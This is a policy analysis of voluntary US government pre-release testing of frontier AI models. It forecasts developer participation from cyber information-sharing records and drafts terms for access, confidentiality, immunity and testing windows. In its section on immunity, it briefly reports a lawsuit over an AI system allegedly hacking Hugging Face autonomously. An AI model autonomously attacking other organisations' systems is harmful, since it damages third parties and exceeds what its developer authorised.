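These figures are rough. They overstate the loss in two ways. They measure revenue rather than profit, though the company would save some of the cost of running the model, and they assume the full 10% would arrive on the first day, though customers take time to adopt a new model. They might also understate it, because some customers might sign long contracts with a rival during the wait. If a competitor overtakes the model 90 days after it was ready to launch, a 30-day delay uses up a third of the model's time in the lead.

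The tests can't always be run side by side. Officials reportedly want models as close to launch as possible, and a developer may still be changing its model in the last few weeks. Testers might also find a serious problem on the final day, and fixing it could delay the launch, although without the test the developer would still have had the problem and not known about it.

### What the developer gets in return

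Government testers can offer expertise that a developer may lack. When Anthropic signed its first US agreement, with the AI Safety Institute in 2024, its co-founder Jack Clark said that the institute's "wide expertise" would help the company identify and reduce risks, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic and OpenAI both later fixed weaknesses that government testers had found, which is better evidence than the praise companies tend to give agreements they have just signed.

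Classified knowledge is harder to replace. A developer can hire good hackers and biologists, but it usually can't find out what intelligence agencies know about a hostile state's weapons programme. Testers who have that knowledge can judge whether a model's answer would really help such a programme. The developer benefits most if the testers can pass on at least a general warning.

Giving access may also help a developer sell to the government. Levi and colleagues think it could improve a company's chances of winning contracts, being selected as a trusted partner and getting early use of federal cyber security resources, though the terms of the order don't say this. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials could use the review to press developers for concessions.

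Developers have less protection from pressure through government contracts than companies that share threat information do. The 2015 Act bars agencies from making a contract conditional on receiving threat indicators, but the June order has no similar clause for access to models.

A test can also be evidence that the developer took care. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, the developer can show that it invited independent experts to look for dangers and acted on their advice. Refusing a test could count against it. The order creates no new civil liability, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* points out, but courts in ordinary negligence cases consider what other companies in the industry do. With five developers already signed up, a plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have accepted testing too.

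The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 gives some idea of what an early warning might be worth. If the model accounted for $18.5 million a day, as in the delay example, the suspension cost about $350 million. If a test run alongside the company's own cost $5 million in staff time and computing, it would pay for itself if it had better than a 1.4% chance of preventing one such suspension. Delaying release by 30 days for a separate test would cost $555 million, which is more than the suspension cost, even if the test was certain to prevent it.

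## Forecasting participation from both records

Each of the five developers that have signed with CAISI has roughly an 80% chance of giving US testers its next flagship model before release. The chance that the testers also get enough testing time and a version with reduced safeguards is about a third. These forecasts are judgements supported by simple arithmetic, so readers can change any assumption they disagree with and see how much the result changes.

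The cyber programmes are a poor guide to how many developers will sign, but a better guide to what happens afterwards, including how participation might change once officials pay less attention.

### Choosing events to forecast

A forecast is only useful if people who disagree about it can later agree on who was right. "Developers will cooperate with the government" is too vague for that. "US government testers had the developer's next flagship model before its release" is much easier to settle, but several of its terms still need defining.

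"Release" is the hardest to define because some customers can use a model well before the public gets it. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cyber security model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The forecasts below count a model as released when the first customer outside the company can use it, which fits how the June 2026 order counts its 30 days.

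The question should cover testing by any US agency, because CAISI has had three names since 2024 and the NSA has its own role under the June order. A "flagship" is the model the developer describes at launch as its most capable.

The forecaster must also decide what evidence will settle the question, and by what deadline. The obvious source is the developer's system card, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the company published on 17 November with a change log. Because developers revise these documents, 60 days after release is a sensible deadline. Google, for example, published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 12 days before it first mentioned the model's outside testers.

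Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials did not disclose even the testing metrics of the secret White House framework, so it can't supply a standard for depth. The threshold here is ten working days, half of what the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

| Measure | Event | When to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
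| Signing | The developer has a testing agreement in force with CAISI or its successor | 31 December 2027 |
| Delivery | US government testers had its next flagship before any outside customer did | 60 days after release |
| Depth | They had it for at least ten working days, with safeguards reduced or removed | 60 days after release |

Many tests will never become public. If testers get early access to 80% of flagship models, and somebody reports this for 60% of those, a question that requires public proof will resolve "yes" only 48% of the time. The forecasts below are about what developers do. Multiplying them by the chance of disclosure gives forecasts of what will be reported.

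### How developers differ from AIS members

There are only about six frontier developers, and each can see roughly what the others do. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free-riding goes unnoticed in large groups. AIS is such a group. In a smaller group, members notice when someone stops contributing and may react, even if none gains enough to justify providing the common benefit alone.

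Olson thought cooperation in such groups was uncertain and depended on some kind of coordination, which officials can provide here by calling each company. He also expected the largest members to contribute more than their share. Anthropic and OpenAI signed about 20 months before the next three developers, which fits that expectation, although two early signers are weak evidence. The small number of developers should increase signing a lot, delivery somewhat, and depth much less, because rivals can't see how long a test lasted.

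A developer also has far more to lose from sharing than a bank that reports a malicious internet address. The bank gives away almost nothing, whereas a model may be the most valuable thing its developer owns. This mainly reduces the depth of access, because a worried developer can agree to a test but offer only an ordinary interface and withhold the helpful-only version.

Rivalry over release dates has a similar effect. AIS members weren't racing each other to market, but a developer that expects a competitor to launch next week will want a short test. It will probably still hand over the model, because a test of three days instead of 15 would be much less conspicuous than a refusal.

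Federal contracts make companies more likely to participate, though the low membership of the Defense Department's programme suggests the effect is smaller than one might think. But the department issued a general invitation to 80,000 contractors, and pressure on a single company evidently works better. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that the White House raised its worries about GPT-5.6 directly with OpenAI, and the company agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models.

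Testing a model takes more skill than receiving a threat indicator, and developers have more reason to give deep access to testers who can teach them something. Britain is better placed to offer this. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers planted no weaknesses and had its security reviewed, so a model could break in only by finding a route they had missed. Both Astra models broke in. Few developers could easily buy such a test elsewhere.

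UK AISI ran its tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI sometimes provides the kind of access that useful testing requires. The institute published its results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI published its system card, so the testers probably had GPT-6.2 Astra before launch or within days of it.

CAISI has struggled to keep the people who could do comparable work. The White House forced out its director Collin Burns, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Turnover like that reduces the depth of US testing.

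### What the threat of a law does

AIS members never faced a serious prospect that Congress would force them to contribute, but AI developers might face a similar threat. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled how the threat of legislation affects whether polluters volunteer. In their model, a polluter accepts a voluntary agreement if it costs less than the polluter would expect to pay under legislation, allowing for the chance that no law passes.

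Suppose a law on compulsory testing would cost a developer $500 million, and volunteering for a test alongside its own would cost $5 million. If refusing would raise the chance of the law from 15% to 25%, refusal has an expected cost of $50 million, so the developer volunteers. If five other developers are cooperating and one refusal would raise the chance by only half a percentage point, the expected cost is $2.5 million, so the developer refuses. The developer volunteers when *d* × *M* is greater than *c*, where *d* is how much refusing would raise the chance of a law, *M* is what the law would cost the developer and *c* is the cost of volunteering.

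The break-even point in this example is one percentage point. A well-publicised refusal by one of six developers could easily have that much effect, whereas one AIS member sharing nothing would have had none. But a threat of this size would not persuade the developer to accept a 30-day delay, which would cost it $555 million on the earlier assumptions. Threats should therefore be more effective at getting developers to sign up and accept quick tests than at getting them to accept long tests.

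The evidence from environmental programmes is mixed. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999) that chemical companies joined partly to avoid the costs of compulsory rules. Seema Arora and Timothy Cason found in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?* (1996) that the largest companies with the most toxic releases were the most likely to join. Still, only about 1,300 of the roughly 8,000 invited companies joined.

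Joining also doesn't guarantee results. The American chemical industry set up its Responsible Care programme after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when it had good reason to fear new laws. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme had no real penalties at the time, and King and Lenox thought it had attracted companies that wanted the reputation without doing the work. A developer that signs with CAISI to calm Congress might behave the same way.

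AI developers have already faced one compulsory scheme. In January 2024 the Biden administration prepared to make them report safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first access agreements seven months later. President Trump revoked the order behind the requirement in January 2025, but both companies kept their agreements. The requirement may have encouraged them to sign, but it evidently wasn't necessary to keep them participating.

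Members of Congress have made several new threats to regulate since then, but none has become law. A bipartisan House bill released on 4 June 2026 would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might soon introduce a safety bill. Senate negotiators also wanted the power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

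A Republican objection then blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, which Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). A week later Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Cantwell will have more influence in 2027, when Democrats control the Senate.

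These proposals are only partly threats. The House bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and the Senate draft would also override state laws. Developers that dislike dealing with dozens of state legislatures might welcome a federal law, even one that required testing.

The administration is sending mixed signals. The September commitment mentions future "laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the commitment only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the end of the matter. According to The Straits Times, Trump's AI task force declared on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

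Six days later the task force held its first official meeting, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027, which is a good date for updating any forecast.

A law that requires government testing before release has perhaps a 15% chance of passing by the end of 2027, with a plausible range of 5 to 30%. That is high enough to encourage developers to sign, but it could also persuade a developer that hasn't signed to wait to see what the law requires.

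### Testing the comparison

The cyber record can be tested against what developers have already done. Participation in the Defense Department's programme was highest in early 2024, when about 8% of eligible contractors were members. If each of the eight American companies in the earlier count had an 8% chance of signing with CAISI, the chance of five or more signing would be about 1 in 7,000. That figure is only a rough guide because the companies influence one another, but the cyber rate clearly doesn't apply to signing.

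The cyber record is almost as bad at predicting whether signatories submit anything. The Defense Department's programme has the highest contribution rate of the cyber programmes, and at most 27% of its members contribute firewall data. All five of CAISI's signatories had reportedly submitted a model by June 2026, which would happen only about once in 700 tries if each had an independent 27% chance of doing so.

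Some of the patterns may still apply, although the rates do not. In both cases, far more organisations joined than did the most useful work. Established participants carried on when legal protection lapsed, while newcomers seemed to hesitate. One large contributor's departure could change the whole programme. These patterns don't depend on how many organisations took part, so they are better evidence for a forecast about six companies than any percentage from AIS.

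### Combining the two records

A simple way to combine the records is to treat the cyber rate as a few extra observations. In 2018, nine of the 252 AIS members (3.6%) contributed. If we give this rate as much weight as ten observations of AI developers, it counts as 0.36 successes in ten attempts.

Suppose that government testers had access to eight of the last ten flagship models before release. If the cyber record is weighted as ten observations, it adds 0.36 successes, for a total of 8.36 in 20, or about 42%. If it deserves the weight of only two observations, it adds 0.07 successes, for a total of 8.07 in 12, or about 67%.

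In general, the beta-binomial estimate is (*mp* + *s*)/(*m* + *n*), where *p* is the cyber rate, *m* is the number of observations that rate is worth, and testers got access to *s* of *n* models. If *m* is 10, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 24% and 60%. If *m* is 2, the 90% range is about 44% to 87%.

The next table shows how the estimate changes with the weight and with the choice of cyber programme.

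| Weight of the cyber record | Using AIS contributors (3.6%) | Using Defense Department firewall data (27%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 observations | 80% | 80% |
| 2 observations | 67% | 71% |
| 10 observations | 42% | 53% |
| 50 observations | 16% | 36% |

The weight given to the cyber record clearly affects the forecast more than the choice of cyber programme does. The tests above support a low weight, because the cyber rates would have predicted signing and first submissions very badly. For forecasting delivery in the next year or so, counting the cyber record as two observations seems about right.

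The eight of ten is invented. The real count would be better to use, but CAISI, which has it, hasn't published it. The nearest public figure is the five of five signatories that had reportedly submitted their latest models by June. That gives 72% with a weight of two and 36% with a weight of ten. Five of five may be too high, because some of those models could have reached CAISI after release.

However, Kelly described a policy of testing in America first. If that policy really covered every new frontier model, US agencies were getting nearly all the leading models from at least Anthropic and OpenAI. The forecast for delivery is therefore 80% rather than 72%.

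The formula also assumes that observations are independent, which can mislead badly. The public record suggests that UK AISI got early access to two named models (o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and missed it for four others in September 2026. Two out of six, with a weight of two, gives 26%. But all four failures followed from one White House policy. Counting them as one failure makes the record two out of three and raises the estimate to 41%. Both figures are probably too low now that the White House has reversed the policy.

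### Forecasts by type of developer

The depth forecasts assume that testers get the model before release. The bracketed ranges show how far each estimate could reasonably move under different assumptions.

| Developer | Signing | Delivery | Depth, if delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the five signatories | 92% (80–97%) | 80% (60–92%) | 40% (20–60%) |
| Meta | 75% (50–90%) | 60% (35–80%) | 30% (10–50%) |
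| Amazon and Nvidia, each | 35% (15–60%) | 25% (10–45%) | 25% (10–45%) |
| Another open-weight developer outside China | 15% (5–30%) | 10% (3–25%) | 60% (30–80%) |
| A Chinese developer | 2% (0–5%) | 1% (0–4%) | Too rare to forecast |

None of the five developers with CAISI agreements is known to have withdrawn. Two agreements have lasted since August 2024 and three since May 2026, a total of about 6.3 years. Counting half a withdrawal, a common rule when none has happened yet, gives a withdrawal rate of about 8% a year and a 92% chance that a given developer will still have an agreement at the end of 2027.

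The chance that all five will is lower, about 66% if they decide independently. It is probably somewhat higher in practice, because anything that drove one developer away would tend to affect the others too. Similarly, if each developer has an 80% chance of delivering its next flagship early, the chance that all five will is only 33%. We should expect about one miss even if the scheme is working fairly well.

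The forecast for depth is the most uncertain. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* summarizes the May agreements and suggests that providing versions with reduced safeguards is optional. Anthropic's promise of staff and computing power should help, but late submission and CAISI's small budget could cut tests short. Multiplying the forecasts for delivery and depth gives a 32% chance of a useful test of a given flagship model.

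Meta will probably sign, if it hasn't already, because a deal may have been close in June. Amazon and Nvidia are under less pressure to sign because fewer people think of them as frontier developers. All three would be new to a process for which the signatories already have staff and routines, so their first tests will probably be shorter.

A company can deliver a single model when officials ask, without signing an agreement. This is one reason Meta's delivery figure isn't much lower than its signing figure.

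Smaller developers of open-weight models have little to gain from CAISI, and the leaked terms of the White House framework exclude their models. But if such a developer did agree to a test, it would probably give good access because it plans to publish the weights anyway. An early leak would spoil some of the surprise at launch but reveal no lasting secret.

By taking part, Chinese developers would give a rival government's intelligence agencies early access to their best models, and Beijing would probably object. CAISI can test open-weight models after release without the developers' consent, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025. The forecast would change only if the two governments made a testing agreement, and past behaviour would then be a poor guide.

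### Other people's forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast of how many developers will give access, or how often. The closest expert judgements, such as WilmerHale's about government contracts, are about the rules rather than participation. If the framework becomes compulsory or part of government contracts, developers should give more access.

Two published forecasts about cyber programmes seem to have greatly overestimated the effect of a change in the rules. One was the Defense Department's membership forecast, and the other was a Senate staff member's guess about the lapse of the 2015 Act. These errors are a good reason to make only moderate changes to a forecast after dramatic news.

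### How events would change the forecasts

Forecasts are easiest to adjust using odds. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. If a leak cut the odds of delivery to a third, they would become 4 to 3, or a 57% chance. Working in odds keeps the result between 0 and 100%, while subtracting percentage points can give a result below zero.

The table applies this method to the five signatories. The size of each change is a judgement.

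| Event | Signing | Delivery | Depth, if delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No major event | 92% | 80% | 40% |
| A government tester leaks a model or a way around its safeguards | 85% | 57% | 14% |
| Someone uses test results in a lawsuit against a developer | 90% | 73% | 31% |
| Congress gives test results legal protection | 94% | 83% | 50% |
| One developer withdraws and suffers no penalty | 85% | 73% | 35% |

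A leak would do the most damage to participation, especially to its depth, because developers could respond by offering only interface access. Security concerns led one federal agency to leave AIS even though it had no competitors. The effect of a leak would depend on its source, since developers might keep working with CAISI if another agency was responsible.

A lawsuit would probably have a smaller effect, because developers already produce many similar documents about their own tests. The effect would be larger if the court treated a government warning as proof of negligence. Developers might then prefer to hear bad test results by telephone, or avoid giving testers a version of the model likely to produce them.

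New legal protection would probably have only a small effect on companies that already take part, just as losing protection seems to have had only a small effect when the 2015 Act lapsed. It should do more to persuade companies to allow deeper access, since the most revealing tests create the most awkward documents. It should also do more to bring in companies that have not yet joined, and might raise the chance that Amazon or Nvidia signs from 35% to about 45%.

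If one developer withdrew, the other four would watch what happened to it. AIS offers little guidance here, because its members couldn't see who had stopped contributing. In a group this small, if a developer left without consequences, the rest would see that they could leave too. The developer that left might also launch sooner. If the government responded by cancelling contracts or imposing export controls, the others could sign and deliver more, although companies that fear the government are unlikely to volunteer more than they must.

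### Whether to use the cyber record at all

A sceptic could reasonably argue that these forecasts should ignore AIS. Its members were mostly invited through a website, had little to offer and got poor data in return. The White House phones AI developers, knows their products by name and has already used export controls to get one of them to change a model, so "voluntary" means something quite different for them. On this view, developers' own behaviour is the best evidence, and the five of five that submitted models are better evidence than nine of 252 members of an obscure data feed.

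This is mostly right about the next year, so the delivery forecast counts the cyber record as only two observations. In the invented example, leaving out the cyber record would raise the estimate from 67% to 80%, which is a noticeable change but smaller than the uncertainty in the real count.

The objection is weaker for a forecast that runs to 2030. Developers currently cooperate under unusual conditions that may not last: the president takes a personal interest in AI, and officials have time to chase individual companies. AIS also began with White House backing, and CISA later stopped promoting it. If officials turn their attention elsewhere, developers will have less reason to commit staff time and delay launches for a test that outsiders will not hear about, and their position will be much more like that of AIS members.

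Forecasts for later years should therefore give the cyber record more weight. With the same invented figure of eight out of ten, counting the cyber record as ten observations instead of two in a forecast for 2030 would lower the estimate for delivery from 67% to 42%. A forecaster who expects Congress to make testing compulsory by then should lower the estimate much less.

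## Choosing terms, and deciding when to make access compulsory

An official drafting a model access scheme should put most effort into the length and quality of the tests, because getting developers to sign has been easier. Congress should also prepare a legal duty to give access before it is needed, because the nearest precedent, a 2022 law on reporting cyber attacks, was still not in force more than four years after it passed.

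Officials can take much of the wording from two existing contracts. Every AIS member signs CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing Terms of Use* (2022), and companies that do joint research with NIST start from its template *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018). Neither was meant for AI models, and some of their clauses would do harm if copied unchanged.

### Limits on use

Under the AIS terms, federal agencies may use an indicator to protect computers, to respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and to prosecute fraud, espionage or the theft of trade secrets. NIST's template is much narrower and lets NIST use a company's confidential information only for the purposes in an agreed research plan.

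The narrow limit suits models better, since developers saw in June 2026 how quickly a reported weakness could lead to export controls. But testers who find an urgent danger must be able to warn people outside the scheme, so the clause needs an exception like the one in the AIS terms. I would leave out "serious economic harm", because officials could interpret it as covering almost any hacking ability.

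> The government will use the model and the test results only to assess security risks and help the developer reduce them. It will not pass them to a regulator without the developer's consent, unless they reveal a specific threat of death or serious injury.

An agency can make this promise only for itself. CAISI can decline to send its results to the FTC, but only Congress can stop the FTC from using results it gets from the developer.

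### Confidentiality

NIST's template limits the confidential information a company shares to what the research plan requires. This limit is sensible in most research, but a developer could cite it to withhold a helpful-only model. The plan should therefore specify which version of the model testers will get.

Two other provisions are worth copying. NIST returns or destroys the company's material when the agreement ends. CISA can ask an AIS member to describe in writing how it protects the data it receives, and developers should have the right to ask the same of the government.

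The confidentiality of test results needs a time limit too. NIST may keep joint research results confidential for up to a year, or up to five in extraordinary cases. A year is enough for most test scores, because the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. Instructions for an attack should stay secret for longer.

A fair objection to secrecy is that the public may never know if testers miss a serious weakness or a political appointee softens a finding. NIST's template preserves employees' rights to speak to Congress and to report wrongdoing to an inspector general. A scheme should keep those exceptions and add a yearly review by the inspector general. These measures would make a pattern of poor tests much harder to conceal, though they wouldn't let the public judge a particular model.

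> Testers will keep the developer's information secret and delete it when the test ends. They will keep test scores secret for one year, and details that could help an attacker for as long as the danger lasts. Staff may always speak to Congress or the inspector general.

### Immunity and its conditions

Judging by the evidence from cyber information sharing, legal protection does little to attract reluctant companies, but it might persuade willing ones to allow more revealing tests. Congress could give participating developers general immunity from lawsuits or limit the protection to the test itself.

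General immunity could protect companies that have been negligent. OpenAI faces a class action over the hacking of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the system acted autonomously. If OpenAI could end such a case by showing that it had taken part in government testing, the court might never consider whether the company had been careful.

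The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has a narrower protection. People suing a company can't use the report it sends to CISA, or any document it wrote solely to prepare that report, but they can still demand its ordinary records. Under a similar rule, the hospital in the earlier example couldn't use CAISI's warning, but it could still obtain the developer's own test results and its engineers' emails about whether to fix the problem. The hospital's case would be somewhat weaker, but developers would have less reason to avoid receiving such warnings.

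The protection should also have conditions, as immunity under the 2015 Act does. One condition should be that the developer answers every serious finding in writing, so that it can't receive the protection and ignore the findings.

> If the developer gives testers the agreed access, does not mislead them and answers every serious finding in writing before release, nobody may use the government's report against it in a civil lawsuit. This protection does not cover the developer's other records or its decision to release the model.

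### Testing windows

The June 2026 order sets no minimum period for government access. A fixed minimum would let developers plan their launches around the test. If rivals accept the same minimum, each developer also has less reason to cut its own test short. The main drawback is that a minimum designed for a flagship model would be too long for a minor update, so updates need a shorter one.

The timetable in NIST's template is a good-faith estimate that the two sides can adjust. This works for open-ended research, but it would give testers little to rely on as a launch date approached.

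The rules for leaving also matter. A company can leave AIS by sending an email. Either side can leave a NIST research agreement with 30 days' notice, or immediately if they can't settle a dispute. A developer that didn't want to hand over a helpful-only version could start a dispute and leave during a test.

> Testers will have each flagship model, with safeguards reduced, for at least ten working days before any outside customer receives it, and each smaller update for at least three. They may ask for more time but cannot delay a release. A developer that leaves the scheme will first complete any test under way.

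### What the developer gets back

Fast, useful results are the easiest thing for a government to offer. Early results may contain mistakes that a later check would catch, but testers can reduce this problem by marking early results as provisional.

Other benefits could favour large developers. NIST's template gives the partner company the first option on a licence, which can be exclusive, to inventions from the research. If CAISI and a leading developer invented a better safeguard together, that developer might be able to keep it from smaller rivals. A testing agreement should drop this clause.

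Supporting a test would also take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If one test requires $5 million in staff time and computing, as assumed earlier, it would cost a company that earns $100 million a year 5% of its revenue, compared with less than 0.01% for Anthropic. The government could pay for small developers' computing, but CAISI's whole $10 million budget would cover only two tests at that price, so Congress would have to provide more money or testers would need a cheaper test.

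Early access to other companies' models is another valuable benefit, but the June order has no public criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Published criteria would at least let a small company see whether it qualifies.

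> Testers will send provisional results within two working days of finding a serious problem and a full report within five working days of the end of the test. Every developer will get the same services. If the government helps invent a safeguard, it will offer that safeguard to all developers on equal terms.

### Publishing who took part

AIS keeps contributors anonymous, which makes sense for a bank that has just been attacked, because being named would reveal its weakness. Disclosing that a government tested a model reveals no such weakness, and with about six frontier developers, anonymity would mostly protect those that refuse access.

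Some developers will dislike publication because it would show when a test had lasted only three days, but that is the main reason to require it. Their worry that rivals would learn their launch dates is more reasonable, and publishing only after release avoids it.

NIST's template would cause problems here too. It gives each side 30 days to check a proposed publication for confidential information, but a list of dates doesn't need that review. It also bars a company from using NIST's name to advertise a related product. The ban on claiming endorsement is worth keeping, but a developer should be free to state that a test took place.

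> Within ten working days of a release, the agency will publish the developer's name, the model, the dates of access and whether the safeguards were on. It will also list flagship releases that it did not test. Either side may state these facts but may not present them as an endorsement.

### Staff

A right to ten days of testing is of little use if nobody is available to run the tests. CISA, which helps to design the June framework, still had hundreds of critical vacancies in September (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

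Liu suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. They would also check the power of the NSA, whose director helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it.

This would add time and let one more organisation see a developer's secrets, but I think it is worth doing given CAISI's turnover and small budget.

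> The agency will keep enough security-cleared staff to start a test within two working days of receiving a model. If the agency starts late, the developer does not have to extend the testing window, and the agency will publish the delay.

### How long the legal basis lasts

Legal protections should last much longer than testing terms. A developer needs to know that a document it creates this year will still be protected if someone sues five years later, whereas a list of tests can be out of date within months.

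Congress restored the 2015 Act retroactively after it lapsed (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, by the law firm Wiley, 2026), but a cautious lawyer can't advise a client to rely on Congress doing that again.

A long term makes it harder for Congress to correct a mistake, so the law should require a review halfway through. NIST's template also has a useful provision for a single 90-day extension while the two sides complete a renewal. A statute could allow a longer extension.

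> The legal protections last ten years, and anything shared in that time stays protected afterwards. If Congress has not renewed them by then, they continue for another 180 days. The agency and the developers will review the testing terms every year.

### Warning signs

AIS lost half its members in one year, and its inspectors never fully explained why. A model access scheme could weaken just as suddenly, so officials should decide what would count as a warning sign before the scheme starts.

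| Measure | Suggested threshold for concern |
| --- | --- |
| Flagship models tested before release | 60% or fewer in a year |
| Length of access | Median below ten working days, or a third shorter than the year before |
| Version supplied | Safeguards reduced in fewer than half of tests |
| Reliance on one developer | More than half of the models tested |
| Feedback | Two reports in a year more than ten working days late |
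| Staff | A quarter of testing posts empty for three months |
| Publication | No figures for six months |
| Legal protection | Less than a year left, with no renewal and no written plan |

These thresholds are judgements, but the first can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose each flagship has an 80% chance of reaching testers early, as forecast for the five signatories. If the signatories release 20 in a year, the chance of testers getting 12 or fewer early through bad luck alone is 3%. With ten releases, the chance of getting six or fewer is 12%, so officials should wait for a second bad year before drawing conclusions.

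The measures are most useful together. A developer could keep the first measure high by submitting every model for only two days, but the second would then fall. Neither measure would show reliance on one developer, just as the total number of indicators shared through AIS did not show that it depended on one company.

Officials told CAISI to pause public reports in June. It was still publishing none in November 2026, and if that continued into December, it seems to have crossed the publication threshold already. Outsiders can't check most of the other thresholds without figures that CAISI isn't publishing.

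### How Congress made incident reports compulsory

The government had long relied on companies to report cyber attacks voluntarily. Two attacks changed lawmakers' minds, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had reached federal agencies through a SolarWinds software update. In 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. Congress passed CIRCIA the next year.

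The law will require critical infrastructure companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA can subpoena a company that fails to report and may pass what it learns to regulators. Congress kept the incentive to cooperate by giving companies that report on time the protections described above.

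None of this applies until CISA finishes the detailed rule. President Biden signed the law on 15 March 2022, and it gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to complete it, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published a proposal in April 2024. Many companies asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

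CISA held more public meetings on its cyber incident reporting rule in June 2026, after a funding lapse at Homeland Security delayed them (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

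CIRCIA is better evidence of how long compulsory rules can be delayed than of how well they work, because nobody yet knows how well companies will comply. If a law on model access passed in early 2027 and was implemented at the same pace, developers would still be free to refuse access in late 2031. Congress could shorten the delay by writing the main terms into the law, which would be easier to do for six developers than for thousands of infrastructure companies.

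CIRCIA also requires much less than model access would. A company has to report an attack after it happens, but it doesn't have to let officials examine its systems beforehand.

### Which laws give access to models

Among the laws already passed, only the EU's gives a government a right to examine a model.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main duty or power | Government access to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
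| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Commission can fine developers since August 2026 | Developer's own tests; incident reports | Yes, on request |
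| Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Not passed | Federal evaluation before deployment | Yes, including weights |
| House draft of June 2026 | Not passed | Audits twice a year | None reported |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Under negotiation when reported | Duty to take reasonable steps against harm; power to block unsafe models | None reported |
| "Kill switch" bill of July 2026 | Not passed | Shutdown on government order in some emergencies | None reported |

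The three state laws require developers to disclose more, but none lets officials run their own tests. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the New York and California duties. Illinois goes furthest by requiring annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such state requirement. Auditors may see much of a developer's work, but the law does not give the state access to the model.

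Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when a developer's documents are not enough to show that it is obeying the law, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But this is a power to investigate, so it doesn't guarantee a routine test before each release.

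The clearest US proposal to make access compulsory is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that did not comply could not deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine would be about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, so the ban on deployment matters far more. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

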